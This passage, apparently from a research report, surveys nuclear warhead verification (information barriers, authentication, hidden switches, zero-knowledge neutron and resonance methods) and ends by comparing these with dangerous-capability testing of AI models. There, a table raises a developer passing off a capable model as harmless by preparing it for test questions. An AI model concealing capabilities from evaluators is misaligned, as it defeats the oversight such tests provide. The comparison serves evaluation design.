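where $M_i$ is the new count in group $i$, $T_i$ is the template's count and $\sigma_i$ is the expected uncertainty in the difference. The number of independent comparisons, $\nu$, is about the same as the number of groups. Two items that differ only by chance should score about 1, and TRIS accepts anything below 4, which corresponds to typical differences of up to twice the expected uncertainty. The designers also enlarged the uncertainties to allow for natural variation between warheads of the same type. This reduces false alarms but gives a good imitation more room to pass.

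TRIS protects the host's data by splitting its electronics into a "red" side, which handles classified measurements, and a "black" side, which connects to a small keypad and screen. A steel plate separates them, and light signals cross it through pinholes. Once a classified measurement begins, the red side can send only numbered codes, and the black side displays a fixed message for each one. A single fault therefore shouldn't be enough to put a secret on the screen.

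For the inspector, the device signs each template with a cryptographic key. The red side makes the key by combining a random number from the host with one from the inspector, so the host cannot forge a signature later with its own number alone. The key is lost when the power goes off. The inspector can also ask the device for a fingerprint of its software and compare it with one from an identical, trusted unit. An electromagnetic scan of about ten minutes checks the welds of the steel case. The random crystal patterns in the welds identify the case and would show whether anyone had cut into it.

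Even so, the host supplied the device that performed most of these checks. Seager and colleagues considered this unavoidable because they ranked protecting classified information above the inspector's confidence.

Sandia's engineers later identified some gaps themselves. According to *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)*, the unit that sorted the detector's pulses sat outside the protected case, and one programmable chip held data that the software check did not cover. Seager and colleagues had already planned to move the pulse-sorting unit inside. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*, by Hamel, Hammon and colleagues (2024), describes the latest version, which puts the red and black sides in separate cases and turns the circuit boards so that inspectors can X-ray them more easily.

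### Trials at Pantex

TRIS grew out of equipment that American technicians used on their own weapons. Since 1994, staff at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles US warheads, have used a portable Sandia system to confirm the identity of stored pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. Template matching worked in this routine use, but no foreign inspector was involved, so the experience could not show whether one would trust the results.

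In 1997 Sandia demonstrated a version for arms control at Pantex and Los Alamos. It displayed only unclassified results, but it ran on a laptop, which an inspector could not easily check, and its case had no means of revealing tampering. *Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) summarises a Pantex demonstration of this system and two rivals. Different types of weapon and component had clearly distinguishable radiation, but identifying an individual weapon was very difficult. A template can therefore confirm that an item is of the declared type, but inspectors need seals, cameras or other records to show that it is the same item they saw earlier. Tewell also notes that setting a sensible tolerance for a match would require measurements of many similar and dissimilar items.

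### The Trilateral Initiative and the green light

The Trilateral Initiative began in 1996 as a feasibility study. It aimed to let the IAEA monitor plutonium and uranium that the United States and Russia had removed from their weapons programmes, some of it still in classified shapes. According to Mayhew, its working group normally met five times a year and drafted both a model legal agreement and the technical design. The initiative completed a method for plutonium but not for uranium.

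The parties soon disagreed over who should supply the equipment. If the IAEA provided it, the United States and Russia would examine it by methods they would not disclose. They might then reject it without giving a reason, or keep it. If they returned it, the IAEA would have to check that they hadn't altered it. The working group decided that all three parties should design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together.

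They ran out of time to try this. In 2002 the American and Russian governments declared the study complete and promised further three-way talks, which never took place. Mayhew believes the parties could probably have solved the equipment problem with more time. This may be optimistic, since later programmes had more time and still did not solve it.

Russian and American scientists continued work on the AVNG outside the initiative. In June 2009 they demonstrated it in both open and secure modes at Sarov, a Russian weapons laboratory, using plutonium samples of several kilograms. Mayhew reports that Russian security officials were satisfied. Their approval was an achievement for certification, but the IAEA would still have had to authenticate the machine for itself.

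American laboratories had meanwhile built two prototypes of their own. They demonstrated the second to a Russian delegation at Los Alamos on 16 August 2000. It measured six attributes of a real pit: the presence of plutonium, its isotopic ratio, its mass, its age, its symmetry and the absence of plutonium oxide. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*, the scientists showed that the pit had the declared characteristics without releasing classified information.

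In Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019), Alexander Glaser, a Princeton professor who works on warhead verification, recalled that Russian inspectors visiting the United States in the early 2000s were shown a green light as confirmation that components were real. One inspector said the test proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery. Glaser thought the inspector had a point, because a host that builds the machine, owns the weapon and controls the room can produce a green light whenever it likes. In 2020, Glaser and colleagues knew of only one case in which the United States had certified an information barrier for use on a classified object in front of uncleared visitors, and those visitors, also Russian, had no means of authenticating it.

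Langner and colleagues report that the prototypes also had intermittent problems that occurred in secure mode but not in open mode. Secure mode hid the diagnostic messages, so the engineers spent a great deal of time looking for the causes. They considered giving the host a private display of error codes, with a one-way connection to reassure the inspector that nobody was using it to tamper with the machine. This would make the machine easier to repair, but it would add another part for the inspector to check.

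### Britain and Norway exchange roles

In 2007 Britain and Norway began the first collaboration on warhead dismantlement between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Norway could not legally learn anything useful about weapon design, so the two sides had to work without secret data. They agreed on a barrier design and each built a prototype from cheap commercial parts. The control box showed a green light if it detected the expected material and a red light if not. Early versions tested for cobalt-60, a common radioactive source that stood in for plutonium.

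They tested the equipment in an exercise based on an invented treaty between two countries, described in *NWS and NNWS* (Høibråten 2011). Norway played Torland, a nuclear power with ten "Odin" bombs, and Britain played Luvania, a country without nuclear weapons that sent inspectors to watch one of the bombs being dismantled. The Norwegians had to protect imaginary secrets, while British weapons experts learned how little an inspector may get to see. The teams believed that inspectors could reliably track a weapon through dismantlement once the technology was mature enough. But they could not solve the initialisation problem of proving that the object at the start was the declared weapon.

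In December 2010 the two countries reversed roles at a site belonging to Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, with real security and safety rules. This exercise went worse for the inspectors. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the hosts withheld the building plans and would not discuss how the weapon container was made. The Norwegian team therefore could not judge whether someone could defeat its seals, or rule out that the hosts might use something in the building to fool the radiation detector. It left without a suitable inspection strategy. An information barrier can work perfectly and still leave inspectors unsure what it has measured, so the host has to disclose a good deal about the surroundings even when it discloses nothing about the warhead.

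The partners then adapted the barrier to check the isotopic ratio of real plutonium. They tested it in 2012 at Dounreay in Scotland on samples of a few hundred grams, improved the analysis, and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognised standards. They also wrote the software twice, once in a high-level programming language and once in low-level code close to the processor's instructions, to see which was easier to authenticate. They still called the barrier "a research tool" and warned that operational use would be challenging.

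### Who touches the equipment last

The host and the inspector both want to be the last to examine the equipment. In the presentation *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, Sandia engineer Tolk (2007) explains why ordinary testing does not reassure the inspector. A host could build in a hidden switch that lets the machine work correctly during tests but falsifies the result in use, and the switch may stay off no matter how many samples the inspector measures.

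After the machine has measured a warhead, the host will not let anyone take the machine apart to look for a switch. If the inspector takes it apart before the measurement, the host will worry about what the inspector added and want to examine it again, and the inspector will then wonder what the host did to it. To address the host's concern, Tolk proposes that only trusted staff should have unsupervised access after certification. This protects the secrets, but the inspector must then rely on seals and tamper-proof cases.

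The host has reason to worry, because even a machine that works as intended can leak information through what engineers call side channels. A short measurement, for example, suggests a strong radiation source. Glaser and colleagues suggest that the device could always wait for an agreed time before showing its result. That would stop this leak, but the host also has to test for radio signals, electrical noise on cables and even sound.

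One remedy is for both sides to work together from the start, as in the Trilateral and British–Norwegian projects, so that each understands every part. This takes years of cooperation, and a government that joins later has to repeat much of the work. A looser alternative is to let the other side examine a finished design. The Russian weapons laboratory VNIITF evaluated the processor that Sandia had developed for its barriers, then began developing its own, according to *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007).

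Random selection deals more directly with hidden switches. The host delivers a batch of identical units, and the inspector picks some to take home and dismantle. If $k$ of the $N$ units are rigged and the inspector takes $n$ of them, the chance of missing every rigged unit is

$$\frac{\binom{N-k}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}.$$

Suppose the inspector takes five units from a batch of twenty. If the host has rigged ten, the inspector will miss them all less than 2% of the time. If it has rigged only two, the inspector will miss both about 55% of the time. But if the inspector also chooses at random which remaining unit to use, there is only about a 7% chance that the host escapes detection and a rigged unit is used.

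These odds assume that the inspector's laboratory can recognise a rigged unit. The method also wastes equipment, since Tolk would never return a dismantled unit to service. Above all, the inspector has to choose a unit before the measurement, because Tolk rules out removing one that has already measured a sensitive item, even though that is the unit the inspector would most like to examine.

Tolk also recommends "blind buys", in which the buyer orders parts anonymously so that no adversary knows which ones to alter. An American system of 2005 to 2008 combined this with random selection. Kütt and Glaser note in their review of earlier barriers that the system used ordinary commercial products, including a version of Windows XP. A supplier is unlikely to have rigged an off-the-shelf computer for a warhead inspection it did not know about. But Tolk also wants inspectors to be able to read all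 the source code, and a large commercial operating system gives them far more to check than a purpose-built program.

Almost everyone in the field recommends simple barriers, but few projects have built one. The American system shown to the Russians in 2000 needed five computers. Glaser says in the Princeton article that designers keep adding features until nobody fully understands the device, and the article cites the British–Norwegian barrier as an example. That seems a little harsh, since that barrier used a simple 8-bit processor and its designers published the software and circuit plans.

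### A barrier built from an Apple IIe

Kütt and Glaser took simplicity much further by building a barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern chip has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, drawn its complete circuit and built a working copy from separate transistors, so an inspector has something to compare it with. The chip's age is also a reason to trust it. To defeat the inspection system, its manufacturer would have had to plant a weakness more than forty years ago, before anyone had designed the system, and have it go unnoticed ever since.

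The old computer was powerful enough for the job. The program takes about 4,000 bytes, and the machine records 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes at a typical counting rate. It sorts them into 12 energy groups and compares these with a template by a chi-square test, much as TRIS does. Kütt and Glaser tested it with a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item and the same source with a little caesium-137 added as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the two sets of scores did not overlap. Princeton Engineering put the cost of the researchers' designs at about $250.

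Glaser and colleagues later tried the method on a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball. They measured it 100 times against its own template, and it passed every time. This suggests that the method would seldom reject a genuine item, at least one that does not change between measurements. Real warheads of the same type, however, differ slightly from each other. The test also does not show how well the method would reject a clever imitation.

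The same paper describes storing the template on a punched card instead of in electronic memory. The host keeps the card secret, but the machine displays a fingerprint of the card's contents at each inspection, so the inspector can see that the host has not switched cards. The host can also cover the card with a mask that exposes a few chosen holes, which could reveal, for example, that the count in one energy group was below a certain limit. An inspector who knows some true facts about the template is more likely to notice if the machine does not work as it should.

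Manufacturers still produce the 6502 processor, so the inspector would have to establish that a given chip was really old or matched the original circuit. Kütt and Glaser planned to examine X-ray microscopy as a way to do this. The prototype also needed a new circuit board to turn the detector's pulses into numbers and a ready-made high-voltage supply, neither of which dates from the 1970s. An old processor also cannot show that the reference warhead was genuine. Glaser presented the device as a benchmark and invited others to simplify or defeat it.

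### The charge of security theater

Roger Johnston and Jon Warner, who looked for weaknesses in security products at Argonne National Laboratory, doubted that better electronics would be enough. In *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes*, they warn that information barriers could become "security theater", measures that look protective but would not stop a determined cheat. They thought engineers could make a barrier reliable and keep it from leaking information. They were much less sure that anyone could make its results believable to inspectors when the inspected country builds, controls and operates the equipment, and said this problem might have no solution.

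They also thought designers were concentrating on the wrong threats. Most work on the inspector's side dealt with software checks, encryption, hidden switches and secure containers, which they did not consider the most likely routes for an attack. Their experience with tamper-indicating seals supports part of this criticism. After studying hundreds of kinds, they concluded that many were easy to defeat and that the staff who checked them rarely had the right training. Most barrier designs depend on some form of tamper detection once the host has certified the equipment.

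Their other evidence is weaker. They listed 25 warning signs of security theater and judged that 17 applied to work on information barriers. Some of the signs are reasonable grounds for concern, such as bringing in vulnerability assessors only when a design is nearly finished. Others, such as pride in the technology or a development team of mostly engineers, would apply to many good products. The paper reports no successful attack on any particular barrier, so the score is better read as a reason to commission an independent attack than as a prediction of its result.

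Designers had already accepted some of these points. About three years before the criticism appeared, Tolk told colleagues to plan for authentication from the start of the design and to let every party look for vulnerabilities. TRIS used a welded case and a scanner instead of the adhesive seals that Johnston and Warner consider almost worthless, and Sandia revised the system after finding faults in it. The British and Norwegian governments openly said that their barrier was not ready for use. These steps do not resolve the objection about who controls the equipment, which is essentially the Russian visitor's complaint about the LED and the battery.

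Johnston and Warner would keep some security theater, because even a weak inspection can build trust between governments and get inspectors into a nuclear facility, where they may learn more from informal conversations than from the official measurement. Such an inspection becomes dangerous when governments treat its green light as proof. Yan and Glaser point to an alternative, a zero-knowledge design from Princeton in which the detectors never record the secret, so no barrier has to hide it.

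## Comparing warheads with zero-knowledge methods

The Princeton design began as a game with marbles, described by Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Alice has two cups that hold the same number of marbles, and she wants to convince Bob of this without revealing the number. She sets out ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and pours that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts their contents. If the buckets match in all nine pairs, he can be fairly sure that they also match in the unopened tenth. Alice then empties one cup into each bucket of the tenth pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the cups held the same number of marbles. Bob doesn't know how many marbles were in the buckets to begin with, so he can't work out how many came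 from the cups.

Alice could hide a difference between the cups by rigging one pair of buckets, but this works only if Bob leaves that pair unopened. The chance of that is one in ten, and Bob can ask to play again.

*Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) showed that Bob still learns a little. Suppose a cup can hold up to 100 marbles and Alice picks her random numbers from 0 to 9,999. If Bob counts a total of 40, he knows the cup held 40 or fewer. Such a low total is unlikely in any one game (the leak is at most 100/10,000, or 1%), but over many thousands of games Bob could work out how many marbles the cup held.

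Fisch and colleagues fixed this by giving Alice four buckets at a time. She puts her random number of marbles in each of two buckets, and that number plus 10,000 in each of the other two. She knows what the cups hold, so she can tell which pair will have totals between 10,000 and 19,999 once the cups are added. She keeps that pair, destroys the other and pours in the cups. Every total in the range is then equally likely whatever the cups held, so Bob learns nothing more no matter how often they play.

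The same paper formally defines a physical procedure as zero-knowledge if nobody could distinguish it from an ideal one, in which a trusted third party examines the objects and announces only yes or no. The definition covers only cheats who want to escape notice, so it can't cover Bob openly smashing a bucket. In *Secure Physical Computation using Disposable Circuits* (2015), Fisch, Freund and Naor acknowledged that they had not yet provided a general theory of how to prove any physical property in this way.

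### Neutrons instead of marbles

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) turned the game into a way of inspecting warheads. A generator fires fast neutrons at an object, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts form an image like an X-ray. No host would let an inspector see such an image of a warhead, so the design ensures that nobody records one during the inspection.

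The detectors are tubes of clear gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid, which is above its boiling point but has not boiled. When a neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet vaporises into a visible bubble. The tubes have no electronics for either side to tamper with. The bubbles also remain in the gel, so the host can "preload" the tubes by exposing them to neutrons beforehand, and the inspection then adds more bubbles.

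Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2013), in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, set out the procedure, which for one inspected item runs roughly as follows:

1. The two sides select a reference warhead at random from a deployment site and bring it, with the item for inspection, to a dismantlement facility. Both objects travel in sealed containers.
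2. They agree on a number, $N_{max}$, which is the count a detector would reach with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces which orientations of the containers and which detector positions she wants to use.
4. The host, working alone, calculates how many bubbles each detector should gain behind a genuine warhead. He preloads two identical sets of detectors with the difference between that number and $N_{max}$, and covers them so that nobody can see the bubbles.
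5. The inspector chooses which set to use with the reference warhead and which with the inspected item.
6. The operators expose both objects to the neutrons, and the two sides count the bubbles.

For each detector, the preload and the expected count must satisfy

$$N_{pre} + N_{exp} = N_{max}.$$

Suppose the agreed total is 5,000. A detector that should gain 3,200 bubbles behind a genuine warhead gets a preload of 1,800. Another detector, behind a thicker part, should gain only 900, so it gets a preload of 4,100. If the item is genuine, every detector finishes at about 5,000. The inspector sees a flat grey image, the same as she would have seen with no object in the beam.

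Because neutrons arrive at random, the counts will vary around 5,000. They follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, so each detector should finish at 5,000, give or take about 71. If the inspected item let through 3,500 neutrons instead of 3,200 at the first position, the detector there would finish near 5,300, more than four standard deviations above the agreed total.

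The preload must vary at random too. If the host put exactly 1,800 bubbles in the detector every time, only the other 3,200 would fluctuate, and the spread would be 57 instead of 71. An inspector who saw enough measurements could work out the secret from the spread. Preloading with neutrons avoids this because the sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count.

Glaser and colleagues first tried the method in computer simulations of the British Test Object, a set of concentric shells that specialists use to calibrate imaging systems for nuclear weapons. The fake had lead rings in place of 7.75 kilograms of tungsten. With $N_{max}$ at 1,000 and a test that wrongly rejected 5% of genuine items, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the fake more than 99% of the time.

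### Why the inspector chooses last

A host with a fake warhead could preload both sets of detectors for a genuine one, but the fake would then leave an image. He could instead preload one set to suit the fake. Since the inspector assigns the sets at random, half the time she will put the fake's set behind the reference warhead and the genuine set behind the fake, and both images will come out wrong. The host therefore escapes one round with probability 1/2. He escapes five with probability

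$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32},$$

or about 3%. This is the chance that a cheat would get through. It is not the chance that this host is cheating, which also depends on how suspicious the inspector was beforehand.

A host who is caught cheating may also reveal secrets, because an image that is not flat contains information about the preload and therefore about the warhead. The protocol guarantees secrecy only to a host who follows it, and its designers consider this a deterrent to cheating.

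Testing many warheads together requires fewer rounds. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) considers 25 warheads and one reference. The host prepares 26 sets of detectors, and the inspector assigns them at random. If one warhead is fake and the host has prepared one set to match it, the two will be paired only 1 time in 26, so the inspector has a 96% chance of catching the host.

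More generally, a host with $s$ fakes among $n$ objects, and $s$ sets to match them, escapes detection with probability $1/\binom{n}{s}$. With 13 fakes among the 26 objects, his chance is about one in ten million. But if all 25 inspected warheads are identical fakes, only the reference differs, and his chance returns to one in 26. Philippe and colleagues, in their 2016 paper on the metal cubes, treat this as the strategy to plan for. They also allow for the possibility that measurement noise lets a mismatched item pass. With ten objects and a 10% chance of this error, the host's chance of escape rises from 10% to 19%.

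### A test on metal cubes

Philippe's team built a small version of the system at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The reference item was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, which stood in for a warhead's container. A single row of seven bubble detectors sat behind it, so the image had only seven pixels. The team summed ten exposures of about four minutes each, which gave an $N_{max}$ of 1,191.

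The team tested one matching item and four fakes. The matching item's counts differed from the agreed total by an amount that chance could explain, since an identical item would deviate at least that much 47% of the time. The team made the first fake by swapping the pattern from left to right, and the next two by adding or removing one steel cube. Chance would produce deviations as large as those from these fakes less than once in a thousand trillion measurements.

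The fourth fake had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one. An identical item would produce a deviation that large 1.3% of the time, so an inspector who rejected only results below 1% would have passed this fake. The team recommended a stricter test or repeated measurements for such small changes.

Philippe told Physics World that this was the first experimental demonstration of a physical zero-knowledge proof. The experiment supports the central claim that a preload and a matching object add up to a flat image with ordinary random noise. However, the team used only one orientation and one neutron energy, and the objects contained no plutonium or uranium. The team also had to correct carefully for a 3.7% variation in the detectors' sensitivity and for bubbles hidden behind others in the photographs used for counting.

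### Fakes with the wrong isotopes

A host could replace weapons-grade plutonium with a less valuable kind in the same shape. The original method might miss the change because fast neutrons pass through both in much the same way. The Princeton group proposes adding measurements with slower neutrons, which cause fission more readily in some isotopes than in others. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) simulates this for eight-centimetre plutonium balls, comparing one with 93.7% plutonium-239 to one with 81.2%. *Superheated Droplet Detector Response to the Source System for Zero-Knowledge Verification* (Jeon, Gilson and colleagues, 2022) describes work on a new neutron source for checking fissile material and on detectors that give a sharper image.

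A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) proposed a different measurement in *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016). It compares both the structure and the isotopes of two objects using nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which the nuclei of each isotope absorb gamma rays at certain energies and then re-emit them.

In their method, a gamma-ray beam passes through the warhead and strikes an "encryption foil", which contains some of the same isotopes in amounts known only to the host. Thick lead shields stop the detectors from seeing the warhead directly, so they record only what the foil re-emits. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the fewer gamma rays at that isotope's energies reach the foil. In a simplified model, the strength of the signal at one energy is proportional to

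$$e^{-\mu D}\left(1 - e^{-\mu' X}\right),$$

where $D$ is the thickness of the isotope in the warhead, $X$ is its thickness in the foil, and $\mu$ and $\mu'$ describe how strongly the materials absorb the rays. The inspector has one equation with two unknowns, so she cannot calculate $D$. But as long as the foil stays the same, she can compare the signal from one warhead with the signal from another.

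Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2017), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tested this with stand-ins. Their "genuine" items were plates of depleted uranium between layers of plastic that represented explosives. In the fakes, lead replaced some or all of the uranium, in amounts that kept the mass per unit area almost the same. They set the alarm at a difference of three standard deviations from the reference:

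| Item | Difference in the uranium signal, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Genuine item, measured again the next day | 1.7 |
| Thin fake, all lead, first measurement | 7.9 |
| Thin fake, all lead, second measurement | 9.8 |
| Thick fake, all lead | 10.7 |
| Thick fake, half lead | 4.6 |

Each object took about an hour to test. Real warheads are much thicker and would take far longer on the same equipment. Vavrek and colleagues estimated that a dedicated facility costing about $5 million could check one uranium design in 15 to 20 minutes per viewing angle. Their worst plutonium case would take about five hours, so their closing claim of less than an hour does not hold for every design. They also did not test fakes with the right isotopes in the wrong shape.

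The MIT method gives up some secrecy in exchange for this sensitivity. Vavrek and colleagues say it is not zero-knowledge, because the inspector sees the detectors' full readings. Each isotope produces signals at several energies, so an inspector might combine enough equations to solve for the unknowns. The proposed remedy is to put extra plates of secret thickness in the beam, so that the inspector could calculate only an upper limit for the warhead. The team left these plates out of the experiment to get a stronger signal.

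Related work uses neutrons at energies that particular isotopes absorb strongly. Hecla and Danagoulian (2018), in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena*, simulated the method and found that a measurement could take less than a second. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, demonstrated it experimentally. The 2018 paper calls the method a zero-knowledge proof. The 2019 paper does not, and aims to protect most of the useful information, not necessarily all of it. Engel and Danagoulian calculate that a filter with one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium would make the inspector's upper limits too loose to be useful.

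### The Sandia review

On 3 September 2014, less than three months after the Princeton paper appeared in *Nature*, Sandia National Laboratories held an exercise to examine the design. The panel included specialists in radiation detection, cryptography and arms control, and one member had already taken part when the Princeton researchers invited others to attack their protocol. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) reports that the panel considered zero-knowledge proofs a useful model for arms control but thought the analogy broke down quickly.

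The panel's most basic objection was the initialisation problem, which affects any template method. A flat image shows that two objects match, but every item a host has ever declared could match because all the containers were empty. The panel contrasted this with a standard example from cryptography, in which Alice proves to Bob that she knows the prime factors of a large number. Bob knows the number too, so he can test her claim against it. The inspector has no such fixed reference unless she already trusts the object used as the template.

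This makes the reference more burdensome to keep than the stored templates in earlier systems. In the conference paper *Zero Knowledge Protocol* (2015), the Sandia group notes that the warhead itself must be present at every inspection, and that the inspector must remain confident that nobody has switched it between inspections.

Like Kane and colleagues, the Princeton group would rely on deployed weapons. Vavrek and colleagues imagine an unannounced visit to a randomly chosen missile site. The panel replied that a host could already have installed a fake on the missile to deceive inspectors. It suggested comparing several warheads from a large missile field, so that a cheating host would have to keep many fakes on duty and weaken its own deterrent. Vavrek and colleagues say the full solution is still an open question and requires classified knowledge of how a country handles its weapons.

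*Punched-Out!!* (Barak, Glaser and colleagues, 2018) describes an early version of punched-card templates. These templates give the inspector some independent evidence about the reference, since a dummy would also have to match whatever features the host's mask reveals. But the templates still need an information barrier, which preloading was meant to avoid.

### When the image is not flat

Any result other than a flat image exposes part of the preload. If the warhead sits slightly out of position, its internal edges show up as lines with too many bubbles on one side and too few on the other. If the generator runs for too short a time, the preload shows through, and if it never runs, the detectors contain the complete negative of the secret image. Taking the detectors away afterwards would not help much, because the panel treated even a look at them as equivalent to handing over the data.

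This makes it hard to show the inspector that the equipment works. She would like to see it reject a fake, but a rejection leaks information. In the 2016 version of the protocol, both sides monitor the neutron source with their own instruments. The inspector can also ask for some detectors to be cleared and exposed again after the inspection. This lets her confirm that the source fired and that those detectors respond properly, but not that the whole system would have caught a fake.

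To limit the damage from a bad measurement, the panel suggested mixing all the detectors in a box before anyone counts the bubbles, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston had proposed in 2013. One wrong count is enough to fail an item, so nobody needs to know where it came from. The inspector would still see the range of counts, however, and the panel was not sure that this was harmless. In the earlier example, a generator that failed to fire would leave counts such as 1,800 and 4,100, which would show how much the warhead's thickness varied.

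Glaser and Goldston's 2015 presentation describes two schemes that let the host check for mistakes before the inspector sees the results. In one, the parties photograph the detectors but leave the film undeveloped. The host then examines the detectors in private and releases them if the image is flat, and the inspector uses the film to check that nobody has altered them. In the other, the parties divide the detectors between them, and the inspector can read her share only after the host is satisfied with his.

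These schemes protect an honest host who has made a mistake, but they also let him refuse to release a result. The panel had considered letting the host look first, and warned that the inspector would lose much of the confidence she gains from choosing the detectors if he could withhold results. He would refuse whether the warhead was misaligned or fake, so the inspector could not tell which it was from his refusal.

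### Errors too small to see

A measurement that looks flat can still contain a small bias. If the same bias recurs, an inspector who keeps the counts can find it by averaging out the noise. The panel worried that information could leak slowly in this way over a series of inspections.

In the 2016 experiment, the team used a convenient approximation when preparing the detectors, which introduced errors of up to 2% in the preloads. For a preload of 1,800, that would be up to 36 bubbles, about half the normal random spread of 71. A single measurement would not reveal an error of that size, but averaging 16 measurements would cut the spread to about 18, half the size of the error. If the error depended on the size of the preload, its pattern across the detectors would reveal something about the warhead's image.

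Better calibration would reduce the bias. Philippe's team also points out that a host can average many images of the warhead before calculating the preload, so that random errors in one image do not carry over into every inspection. The Sandia panel proposed that the host keep the detectors and the results so that the inspector could not combine them.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser's definitions show why the problem may never disappear entirely. If $X$ is the secret property and $Y$ is what the inspector observes, perfect zero-knowledge requires $Y$ to have exactly the same distribution for every acceptable $X$. Statistical zero-knowledge requires only that nobody can tell the distributions apart statistically. A real inspection can aim only for this weaker standard, because no two warheads of the same type are exactly identical. Differences too small to detect in one measurement may then become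 detectable after a hundred.

### The cost of repetition

In digital cryptography, two parties can repeat a challenge hundreds of times in moments. The Sandia panel expected each warhead measurement to take from tens of minutes to hours, and did not think anyone could do many more than tens per object. When two items are compared $N$ times, the chance of catching a cheat is $1 - 0.5^N$, so reaching 95% takes five comparisons and reaching 99% takes seven. The panel asked how much it would help to test a larger group together, and Philippe, Barak and Glaser answer this with an example of 25 warheads.

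Larger groups make a false alarm more likely, because real measurements sometimes reject genuine items. If each of 26 genuine objects had a 5% chance of failing, there would be about a 74% chance of at least one false alarm. The Princeton group would retest the flagged items. This works statistically, but the panel doubted that either side would tolerate even a temporary finding that a warhead was fake. A host might also fail a test on purpose. The panel gave the example of Saddam Hussein, who said that he had wanted his neighbours to believe he had nuclear weapons while assuming that the CIA would work out that he did not.

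### Convincing other countries

A zero-knowledge proof normally convinces only the person who takes part in it. If Alice proves something to Bob, Bob can show John a record of the exchange, but John cannot rule out that Bob made it up. Cryptographers usually consider this an advantage. But the panel noted that in arms control, the host and inspector may both want other countries to believe the result, and those countries may want proof that the two did not collude.

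The panel offered no remedy, nor does the 2016 experiment or Philippe, Barak and Glaser's paper on protocol design. A flat image looks the same whether the inspection was genuine or staged, so an outside country has to trust either the inspector or the random choices she reports. This matters less for a treaty between only two rivals, who have little reason to help each other cheat, than for a treaty with other members who must rely on the two rivals' findings.

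### What the reviewers wanted to keep

The panel thought that letting the inspector choose at the last minute was one of the most valuable parts of the design, and that it could work with other kinds of detector. The choice gives her a role in a measurement that the host otherwise controls, and reduces how much of the equipment she has to authenticate. The panel also liked that the detectors in principle contain no secret after a successful test, so the inspector can take them away and examine them. The host cannot allow this with an ordinary information barrier.

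Philippe, Barak and Glaser apply similar reasoning to information barriers, which they regard as zero-knowledge proofs with a very simple output and very complicated equipment. In one of their examples, the inspector supplies a barrier that can report only pass or fail. The host uses it inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals, commits to the result, and then keeps the device. The host can take it apart before releasing the result, because a dishonest inspector could have designed it so that a pass or fail revealed some other fact.

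Sandia has also developed its own zero-knowledge method, CONFIDANTE. Marleau told R&D World that it does not need an instrument preloaded with sensitive information, and that inspectors can take the measurement in real time.

### From the laboratory to a treaty

No arms control treaty has used a zero-knowledge method to check a warhead. According to *Physicists developing novel technique that could facilitate nuclear disarmament* (2014), such a method would be most useful for checking the stored and shorter-range weapons left out of New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, which number more than 4,000 in each country's arsenal.

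The main laboratory tests used metal stand-ins instead of weapons. Princeton's announcement of the 2016 experiment, published by Innovation Toronto as *PPPL and Princeton demonstrate novel technique that may have applicability*, lists practical questions that remained. The two sides would need to find a way to store preloaded detectors that satisfied the inspector without exposing the secret, and to establish that they could safely fire neutrons at real warheads where the host keeps them.

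Researchers have since tried other combinations of physics and cryptography. *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads* (2023) explores neural networks that analyse measurements without decrypting them, and says that decades of research have not fully worked out an optimal protocol. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, use digital cryptography to track declared warheads rather than to check what is inside them.

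Universities cannot settle the remaining questions about real weapons on their own, because they have no warheads or classified designs to test. Vavrek and colleagues therefore call for work with the American weapons laboratories, and possibly the Russian ones, which could measure weapons materials in realistic shapes and judge whether the results revealed anything secret.

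## What carries over from warheads to AI models

A warhead inspector and an AI evaluator both want a believable answer about something they are not allowed to examine. The inspectors' procedures are fairly easy to reuse in an AI test, but their measurement methods are harder to reuse because a model differs from a warhead in what it gives off, how easy it is to copy, and what an evaluator can compare it with.

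| Feature | Warhead inspection | Dangerous capability test | What to ask about the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Mostly the host's | The developer's and the evaluator's | What can each side see at every step? |
| Released result | Pass or fail | A score, a report or whole transcripts | Did both sides agree on it beforehand? |
| Usual cheating | Host passes off a dummy as a weapon | Developer passes off a capable model as harmless | Could the developer have prepared the model for the questions? |
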